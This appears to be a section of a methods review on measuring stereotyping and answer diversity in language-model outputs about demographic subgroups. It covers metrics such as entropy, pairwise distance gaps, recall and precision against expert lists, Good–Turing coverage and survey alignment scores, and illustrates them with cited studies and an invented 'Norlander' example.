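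Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, avoided subjects on which models could have learned a group's typical opinions. They showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, and asked for words that came to mind. The models' words had lower entropy than people's at each of the four temperature settings they tried. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.)

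They also asked people and models to predict what members of a group, such as introverts or Republicans, would see. Language models then guessed from the words alone which of two groups each prediction was for. They were right 57% to 79% of the time for people's predictions, depending on the pair of groups and the model guessing, and up to 99.9% of the time for GPT-4o mini's. When people described what they themselves saw, accuracy was 46% to 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's predictions could therefore make groups look almost completely distinct even though their members' own descriptions barely differed.

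The most capable model in any of these studies is GPT-5.1, one of seven that Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and gave each model a respondent's profile, including age, education and occupation. The model then answered 55 of the survey's questions as that person.

In 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers for a respondent were closer to the centre of that person's demographic group than the person's real answers were. The centre is the median human answer to each question. If the model had substituted another random member of the group, this would have happened about half the time.

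They also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation in which the person asked for career or investment advice and revealed the same facts. The table shows the average correlation between a respondent's real answers and the model's, and how often the model's answers were closer to the group's centre.

| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation | Closer to centre, profile | Closer to centre, conversation |
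|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles improved the correlation for five of the seven models, but most models gave answers that were closer to the centre of a person's group than the person's own answers were. In six of the seven, answers within a group also varied less than people's did. This matters for the reference distance because an auditor who took closeness to the group's centre as a sign of good representation would give the highest rank to the models that stereotype most.

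Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversations preserve individuality better than profiles, since the average rate fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. But answers can move away from the group's centre without moving closer to the individual's own. For four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, the answers after a conversation matched people's real answers less well than answers produced with no information about the person, so some of the extra individuality was probably noise.

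### Why models favour the most common answer

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, studied "silicon samples", the simulated respondents that some researchers use in place of survey participants. They had GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answer questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration as people with various demographic profiles. Compared with a 2020 survey of American voters, the models severely under-represented minority opinions within groups.

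Biased training data could cause this, but Li and colleagues offer another explanation. Suppose a share p of a group holds one opinion and the rest hold another, and the model gives the first opinion with probability q. Its chance of matching a random member is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The slope of r with respect to q is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half, so a match is most likely at q = 1, when the model always gives the majority's opinion. If 60% of a group supports a policy, a model that also supports it 60% of the time matches a random member with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A model that always supports the policy matches with probability 0.60, but the Simpson's index of its answers falls from 0.48 to 0.

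This proof depends on what training rewards. Li and colleagues assume a reward for matching, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson similarly blame cross-entropy, the standard loss function for predicting text. But cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. In the 60–40 example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an average loss of 0.97 bits, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.67, because the loss is high whenever the minority opinion comes up. The argument therefore applies better to later training that rewards a single preferred answer than to the initial training on text.

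Answers close to a group's average can be sensible. If a prompt gives only a person's profile, the group's average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. It is a poor choice only if the answers are meant to show what the group's members are like, because they must then vary as much as the members do.

### When variety is a bad sign

Random answers score high on all the measures of variety. If a model picked one of five options at random, with equal probability, its answers would have the highest possible Simpson's index (0.80) and entropy (2.32 bits).

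Raising the temperature has a similar effect. At temperature T, the model in effect raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 1.4, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become about 0.57, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. The same adjustment makes thousands of unsuitable words more likely. GPT-4 wrote gibberish when Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised its temperature to 1.4. Its answers contained as many unusual phrases as people's only at that temperature, and they were still less varied on the other three measures.

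Irrelevant detail can also increase measured variety. In another test, models received invented descriptions of people, such as someone with a cat named George. GPT-4's answers scored highly on one measure of variety, partly because they repeated details from the descriptions.

A group whose members agree should get uniform answers. If 90% of them hold one opinion and 10% hold another, the Simpson's index of their answers is 0.18, so a model whose answers have an index of 0.80 overstates their disagreement. Similarly, if every member of a subgroup should hear about a particular cancer risk, answers that vary on this point will leave some members uninformed. In the persona studies, a model answers as a member of a group, where some disagreement is natural, but the GPT-3.5 health audit collected advice. The subgroups with the most varied answers in that audit may have received more tailored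 information, or just less consistent advice.

People can also disagree about which differences count. Two stories might have different plots but the same kind of hero, and whether they count as varied depends on what the reader cares about. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* proposes a framework in which the people affected specify the context and values for judging variety, and uses it to examine gender in stories by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

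### Comparing a model's variety with people's

The usual solution to these problems is to compare the model's variety with a suitable benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studied how similar different models' answers to open-ended prompts are, compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with the similarity of answers to different prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalyses the data and argues that this comparison sets too low a bar, because answers to the same prompt share a language, topic and style and are roughly the same length.

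The reanalysis instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. If the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, one answer might describe a river and another a thief stealing hours. Features shared by such answers accounted for much of a similarity floor of about 0.7. An average similarity of 0.75 among answers for Hmong Americans would therefore not show that the answers are nearly identical.

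For opinions and experiences, people's own answers are a better benchmark. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, use the within-group pairwise distance gap:

gap = |mean distance between people in a group − mean distance between simulated people in that group|

They used three small models to simulate 100 participants in a long-running British household survey, and tried several ways of describing each participant. The table gives the gap for five of these ways, where lower is better.

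| Information about the person | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| Demographic profile | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Profile and five events from other people's lives | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| Profile and five relevant events from the person's own life | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.267 |
| LifeMem | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.252 |

LifeMem, the researchers' own method, adds a small set of model weights trained on each person's life history. With no information, every simulated person gets the same prompt, and the researchers switched off random sampling, so the answers should be identical. The gap of about 0.56 is therefore probably close to the full variety among real people. If so, profiles recovered roughly a third of that variety in Llama, and LifeMem about half. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes didn't help much, and with Llama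 and Ministral the gap was larger than with a profile alone.

In all three models, adding events from strangers' lives produced more than half of the improvement that came from adding the person's own events (third row). The strangers' events were false for that person, but they made the simulated people differ from one another. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a model describes individuals correctly.

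In a separate test, the same researchers looked at variety within groups and separation between groups together. They divided 2,000 World Values Survey respondents into three groups by social and economic status and calculated a silhouette score. For each person, let a be the average distance to others in the same group and b the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

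averaged over everyone. It is near 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. Real respondents scored −0.02, so their status revealed almost nothing about their answers as a whole. Llama's simulated versions of them scored 0.19.

An auditor could calculate the same score from the answers for Korean and Hmong Americans. A distance of 0.2 between the two averages means little if answers within each subgroup are typically 0.5 apart, but if those answers are typically only 0.05 apart, the two groups are almost separate.

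The auditor should also record whether the model's answers vary more or less than real members' answers, not just the size of the gap. If real members' answers are 0.40 apart on average, a model whose answers are 0.25 apart understates how much members differ, and one whose answers are 0.55 apart overstates it, but the absolute gap is 0.15 for both. The comparison is only fair if people and models answer the same question at similar length, and if the auditor removes group names and uses the same encoder for all the answers.

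The answers can be wrong even when the gap is zero. If 90% of a group supports a policy and 10% opposes it, a model that reverses those figures still produces the right amount of variety.

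## Coverage and accuracy measured against outside evidence

To find out whether a model's answers are true of a subgroup, an auditor has to compare them with evidence from outside the model. This could be a list of the conditions that matter most for the subgroup if the answers give health advice, or a survey of its members if the answers are about opinions.

### Recall and precision

Researchers who study search engines use two measures that suit this comparison. Recall is the share of an independent list that the answers include, so it measures coverage. Precision is the share of the answers' claims that outside evidence supports, so it measures accuracy. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply both to long answers from language models:

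recall = facts on the list that the answer covers / all facts on the list

precision = claims that the evidence supports / all claims in the answer

The invented Norlanders illustrate how much these measures can differ from the reference distance. Suppose a model names five health conditions for each group and gives each equal space. For "Norlander" it names heart disease, diabetes, depression, asthma and back pain. Doctors who haven't seen the answers then list the five conditions that matter most for Coast and Hill Norlanders.

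| | Coast | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' list | heart disease, diabetes, skin cancer, hepatitis B, hearing loss | heart disease, diabetes, tuberculosis, iodine deficiency, hepatitis B |
| Model's answers | heart disease, diabetes, depression, asthma, anaemia | heart disease, diabetes, tuberculosis, iodine deficiency, snake bites |
| Distance from "Norlander" | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Recall | 0.4 | 0.8 |
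| Precision | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The distances are total variation distances. The precision figures assume that all five conditions in the Coast answers are real concerns, though some are minor, and that snake bites are not a problem in the hills.

The Coast answers are three times closer to the reference category but cover half as much of what Coast people need to know. Precision doesn't reveal the lower coverage, because everything in the Coast answers is true.

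A model can raise its recall just by writing more. Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 200 prompts on varied topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list, and GPT-4o-mini made about five. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44% against 43%), but its precision was much lower (29% against 39%).

Those precision figures are low mainly because of claims that the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted. If few researchers have studied a small subgroup, such as Bhutanese Americans, a true claim about it may have no published support, and an auditor who counted that claim as an error would penalise the model for a gap in the research. It is better to report contradicted and unsupported claims separately.

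The result also depends on how the check is worded. In the GPT-3.5 health audit, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues asked whether each condition was more common in the group. Heart disease would fail that test in any group with an average rate, even if it were the group's leading cause of death.

### Which conditions count for more

Plain recall treats hearing loss and heart disease as equally important. Weighted recall gives each fact on the list a weight wₖ:

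weighted recall = Σ wₖ cₖ / Σ wₖ

where cₖ is 1 if the answer covers fact k and 0 if it doesn't. Jafari and colleagues had a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5, once for its relevance to the question and once for its importance to the topic, and combined the two ratings. For health advice, the auditor could use severity or prevalence instead.

Suppose the doctors give heart disease a weight of 5 for Coast Norlanders, diabetes 3, skin cancer 1, and hepatitis B and hearing loss 0.5 each. The Coast answers cover 8 of the 10 points, so their weighted recall is 0.8. For Hill Norlanders, the doctors give hepatitis B a weight of 5, heart disease 2, and the other three conditions 1 each. The Hill answers omit only hepatitis B, but that lowers their weighted recall to 0.5. Weights can reverse the ranking given by plain recall, so the auditor should settle them before seeing the answers and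 report plain recall as well.

Weighting by prevalence gives little credit for mentioning a rare disease, even if it is unusually common in a subgroup. Hmong women, for example, have an unusually high rate of cervical cancer, but a model that left it out of its answers about Hmong people would lose almost nothing on a prevalence-weighted score, because the disease is rare compared with diabetes.

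Counting the facts specific to a subgroup separately reveals such omissions. Suppose the doctors' list for Norlanders in general has the same five conditions as the model's "Norlander" answers. Three conditions on the Coast list are then specific to Coast, and the Coast answers include none of them. The Hill answers include two of the three conditions specific to Hill.

This count has to start from the outside list. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues instead counted the conditions that GPT-3.5 named for only one subgroup. Thirteen of the 21 subgroups had none, and the Hmong, Indian and Okinawan answers had the most, with three each. One of the Hmong three is "healthy lifestyle choices", which isn't specific to Hmong Americans. Research does support listing trauma for five of the subgroups, but it doesn't count for any of them because they share it.

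### When no complete list exists

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that it is practically impossible to determine exactly which facts an answer should include. One shortcut is to use the typical number of claims made by a collection of models as the target. But if every model leaves out cervical cancer, the target won't reflect the omission.

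Jafari and colleagues built their lists with a program that retrieves documents about the question, has a language model extract short facts from them, and merges the duplicates. The lists can only be as good as the documents. They also depend on the model's instructions, which are to extract new or unusual facts and avoid general statements that apply to many things. On a question about a subgroup's health, these instructions could exclude ordinary advice about diabetes and favour facts that make the group seem exotic.

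For a small group, asking experts is probably better. The auditor can have clinicians and community health workers list conditions independently, then pool the lists. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many conditions are still missing. Suppose one expert lists 10 conditions, another lists 8, and 4 are on both lists. The first expert listed half of the second's conditions. If the first expert also listed half of all relevant conditions, there are about 20 in total, and the pooled list has 14. The true total is probably higher, because experts tend to think of the same prominent conditions first.

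An incomplete list is still useful if the auditor describes it accurately. The review of cancer disparities that Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues used can show whether answers cover known cancer risks, but not whether they cover a group's health needs in general.

### How much of the model's repertoire the auditor has seen

An answer might also lack a condition because the auditor collected too few answers. The Good–Turing estimate addresses this problem. I. J. Good published it in 1953, drawing on his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, they needed it for breaking codes. The estimate is

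share of the repertoire sampled ≈ 1 − n₁/N

where N is the total number of mentions and n₁ is the number of conditions mentioned exactly once, known as singletons. The remainder, n₁/N, estimates what *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls the missing mass, the total probability of everything that hasn't yet appeared.

For example, if the Hmong answers contain 5,000 mentions of conditions and 50 conditions appear only once, the estimated coverage is 1 − 50/5,000 = 0.99. The next mention therefore has about a 1% chance of being a new condition. This is because a mention removed at random has a 50 in 5,000 chance of being the only mention of its condition, so after a sample of 4,999 mentions, the next one would have had about a 1% chance of being a new condition.

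The estimate concerns what the model would output, not what is true or important. A model that produced "diabetes" every time would have no singletons and therefore a perfect score.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related method to estimate how many diseases nine language models could name. They asked each model 3,000 times for 50 diseases and discarded any name missing from a catalogue of 11,872. They then estimated how many more diseases would turn up in 100 times as many answers. Qwen2.5-7B named 763 diseases, and its estimated total was also 763, so it seemed to have named every disease it could, but these made up only 6% of the catalogue. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases, less than a quarter of its estimated total of 7,564, but still covered more of the catalogue than Qwen did.

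Estimating so far beyond the sample is risky. For Mistral 7B, the method estimated 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds, which is impossible because the second group includes the first. The basic Good–Turing estimate is safer because it only predicts the next mention, but it can't show how many conditions make up the missing 1%.

If the estimate is low, a missing condition may not have come up yet. An auditor can also check a single condition directly. If cervical cancer is absent from 1,000 independent answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model mentions it in fewer than about 0.3% of answers to that prompt.

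The calculation needs the complete counts. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues dropped every condition with fewer than five mentions, so their published lists contain no singletons, and the formula would give 100% coverage for every group. The auditor also needs to merge variant names for the same condition, because counting them separately would produce too many singletons and underestimate how much of the repertoire the sample covers.

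### Matching a group's opinions

A question about gun laws has no correct answer to put on a list, but a survey can show how a group's opinions divide. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it. For each question they recorded the probability the model gave to each option, then calculated

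alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and the group's answers, and N is the number of options. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next option, "a fair amount", has a distance of 1 and an alignment of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always chooses "not at all" has an alignment of 0.

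All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The groups that the models matched worst included people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. One model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden. An auditor who looked only at the most popular answer would have concluded that it represented Democrats well.

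A high alignment score is weak evidence too. In the published results by ideology and income, the best match for every group was ada, the smallest OpenAI model in the study. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models which group to imitate, most of the others improved a little, but ada did not. A possible explanation is that ada spread its probability over the options almost regardless of the question. A model that spread its probability evenly would score at least 0.5 on any four-option question, whatever the group thought.

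da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured this problem directly. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey into as many as 687 groups by country, age, education and other traits, and compared them with models that included GPT-5.6 Terra. As a baseline, they gave every group the same answer, the average across all the groups. On a similar 0-to-1 scale, this baseline scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. It did at least as well as the models in 157 of 164 tests, although it contains no information about any group.

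They therefore added a score for whether the pairs of groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model, much like Robbani's comparison of distances. The median score was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Some models exaggerated the differences between groups, but they rarely matched the survey on which groups differed most.

Giving a model more detail about the person it is simulating may not improve its answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from US respondents. Detailed descriptions of the respondents brought no clear overall improvement, and the distortions were concentrated in a few questions and in under-represented subgroups.

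### Right answers in the wrong combination

A model can match a group on every question separately and still get its members wrong. Suppose half of a group supports a new motorway and half supports a new railway, and nobody supports both. A model simulates the group as follows:

| | Real members | Simulated members |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway only | 50% | 0% |
| Railway only | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 50% |
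| Neither | 0% | 50% |

Support for each project is 50% in both columns, so a question-by-question comparison gives a perfect score. But real members who want the motorway oppose the railway, while simulated members who want the motorway also want the railway. The correlation between the two answers is −1 among real people and +1 in the simulation.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, proposed a framework in January 2026 that compares correlations as well as separate answers. It has three parts. The first is dissimilarity, the average distance between the model's answers and the survey's:

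D = (1/|Q|) Σ d(model's answers to q, group's answers to q)

Q is the set of questions, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. For ordered options it is the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum, and for unordered ones it is the total variation distance. Next, the framework compares the average variance of the model's answers with that of people's:

V = (1/|Q|) Σ variance of the answers to q / (highest option − lowest option)²

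For the correlations, the researchers calculate each subgroup's average answer to every question, then correlate each pair of questions across the subgroups. This produces one table of correlations from the survey and one from the model. Correlating the tables' entries shows whether the same questions go together. The root mean square error (RMSE) shows how far apart the entries u and v typically are:

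RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²]

Williams and colleagues tried this on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten subgroups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They steered the model either with a persona prompt, which told it to answer as a member of the subgroup, or with OpinionGPT, a set of add-on weights for Phi-3 trained on Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. They collected 500 answers per question from each version.

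OpinionGPT matched the answers to individual questions better, with an average dissimilarity of 0.198 against 0.219 for persona prompts. Its answers often varied more than people's did, while answers from persona prompts varied much less. When prompted to play a liberal, the model gave the same answer all 500 times to 17 of the questions. Persona prompts did better, however, at matching the correlations between answers. The table also shows scores for shuffled survey data as a lower limit and for two random halves of the survey as an upper limit.

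| | Correlation, single questions | RMSE, single questions | Correlation, 12 topics | RMSE, 12 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Shuffled survey | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Two halves of the survey | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Both methods are far closer to the shuffled data than to the real survey. This may be partly because such a small model is erratic. Reversing the order of the options moved its average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers reversed the order in half of the samples to balance this out.

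The framework wouldn't detect the motorway error, though. Phi-3 answered each question separately, so no simulated person answered two questions, and the correlations are between subgroup averages. A model that exactly matched every subgroup's answers to each question would also match these correlations, whatever combinations of opinions individual members held.

The test detects small errors that change the order of the subgroups. Suppose three subgroups average 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 on each of two questions, so the correlation between the questions is +1. If a model gets the first question right but gives 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50 for the second, no average is off by more than 0.04, but the correlation is −1.

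Testing combinations of opinions within a group requires the model to answer the whole questionnaire as one person. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 models this way, using the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. The correlation between the model's table and the human one was 0.73 for the median model and 0.81 for the best, compared with 0.92 for the real answers of the same 100 people. These results look far better than Phi-3's, but the tests are very different, and a questionnaire with many items on the same theme probably has an easier pattern to reproduce.

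They also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Drawing answers at random from these probabilities made the separate distributions realistic. But because each answer was drawn independently, it also weakened the match with the human correlations for every model, by more than half for seven of them.

Even a model that used the profiles perfectly would have gained little from them. A statistical model fitted to other employees' profiles and answers predicted individuals' answers only 1% better than a forecast that ignored the profiles. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that language models' answers nonetheless match what a profile suggests much more closely than real people's answers do.

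### More women, described in the same way

An auditor can also count how often a group appears in a model's outputs and compare the count with official statistics. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to describe people in 63 occupations without mentioning gender in the request. They used pronouns and titles such as "Ms." to identify each character's gender. In most occupations, including male-dominated ones, women made up a larger share of the characters than of the US workforce. No non-binary people appeared in the GPT-3.5 or Llama texts.

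The researchers then compared how the models described women and men. For each occupation, they found the words that were significantly more common for one gender and removed the pronouns. They did the same with texts from prompts that did specify a woman or a man, and used those words as targets. To measure how close one set of words C is to a target set T, they used the Chamfer distance:

CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) Σ min d(c, t)

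For each word c in C, the formula takes the cosine distance to the nearest word t in T, then averages these distances. The bias score for a set S is the difference between its distances to the two targets:

score = CH(S, words for specified women) − CH(S, words for specified men)

Suppose S has two words. Their distances to the nearest words for specified women are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.20. Their distances to the nearest words for specified men are 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.45. The score is 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25, and the negative sign means that S is closer to the words for women.

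In every occupation and model that Mickel and colleagues could test, the words for female characters were closer to those for specified women, and the words for male characters were closer to those for specified men. The match was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5. Words related to empathy, yoga, advocacy and inspiration were more common for women, and words related to sport for men. Mickel and colleagues warn that developers who only make women appear more often may spread these depictions further.

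This use of embeddings is more informative than the reference distance. The targets are explicit, and a reader can look up which words produced the score because the formula matches individual words instead of averaging each set into one vector. But the targets come from the same models, so the score shows that the models describe women consistently, while the researchers relied on their reading of social science to judge that the wording is stereotyped. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found gender stereotypes in this older kind of word embedding, and those stereotypes could affect the distances.

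The Chamfer distance depends on its direction. CH(C, T) is small when every word in C has a close match in T, even if much of T has no match in C. An auditor could therefore use the distance from a doctors' list to a model's answers to estimate recall, and the distance in the other direction to estimate precision. These estimates could be dangerous for medical facts, because "hepatitis B" and "hepatitis C" may have very similar vectors, and an answer that named the wrong one would get nearly full credit.

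### What outside evidence costs

Good evidence is hardest to find for the groups that most need checking. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues note that surveys have trouble reaching small ethnic communities, some communities distrust official data collection, and census districts can leave people out. The sources can also be old. The audit compared answers from 2024 with a Hmong cervical cancer rate published in 2010 and breast cancer findings from 2011. If screening has changed the rates since then, a correct answer could look wrong.

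Small survey samples make it hard for an auditor to measure a model's accuracy. If a survey includes 50 members of a group and half of them support a policy, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the auditor can't reliably tell a model that gives the true figure from one that is 10 points off. Combining groups makes the estimates more precise but hides the differences between them that the auditor wanted to study. Santurkar and colleagues, for instance, treated "Asian" as one group when they tried to steer models towards particular groups.

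The definition of a group may also differ between the model and the evidence. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the prompt described a "German" as someone born and raised in Germany, the survey counted anyone born there, and OpinionGPT's training data counted anyone who wrote on a forum for asking Germans questions. These differences could explain some of the mismatch between the model and the survey. Census categories avoid part of this problem because health agencies use them too.

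Official statistics and a group's own account may also disagree. Medical records might show that hepatitis B is a subgroup's most unusual risk, while its members say their main health problem is finding a doctor who speaks their language. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that models often describe groups as outsiders see them, which makes members' accounts more important. But people can misjudge their own risks, and respondents sometimes give pollsters the answer that sounds best. An auditor with both kinds of evidence can calculate recall against each list separately. If the model's answers about Hmong patients cover 80% of the medical list and 30% of the members' list, averaging the scores to 55% would hide that the model has learned about these patients mainly from their doctors' point of view.
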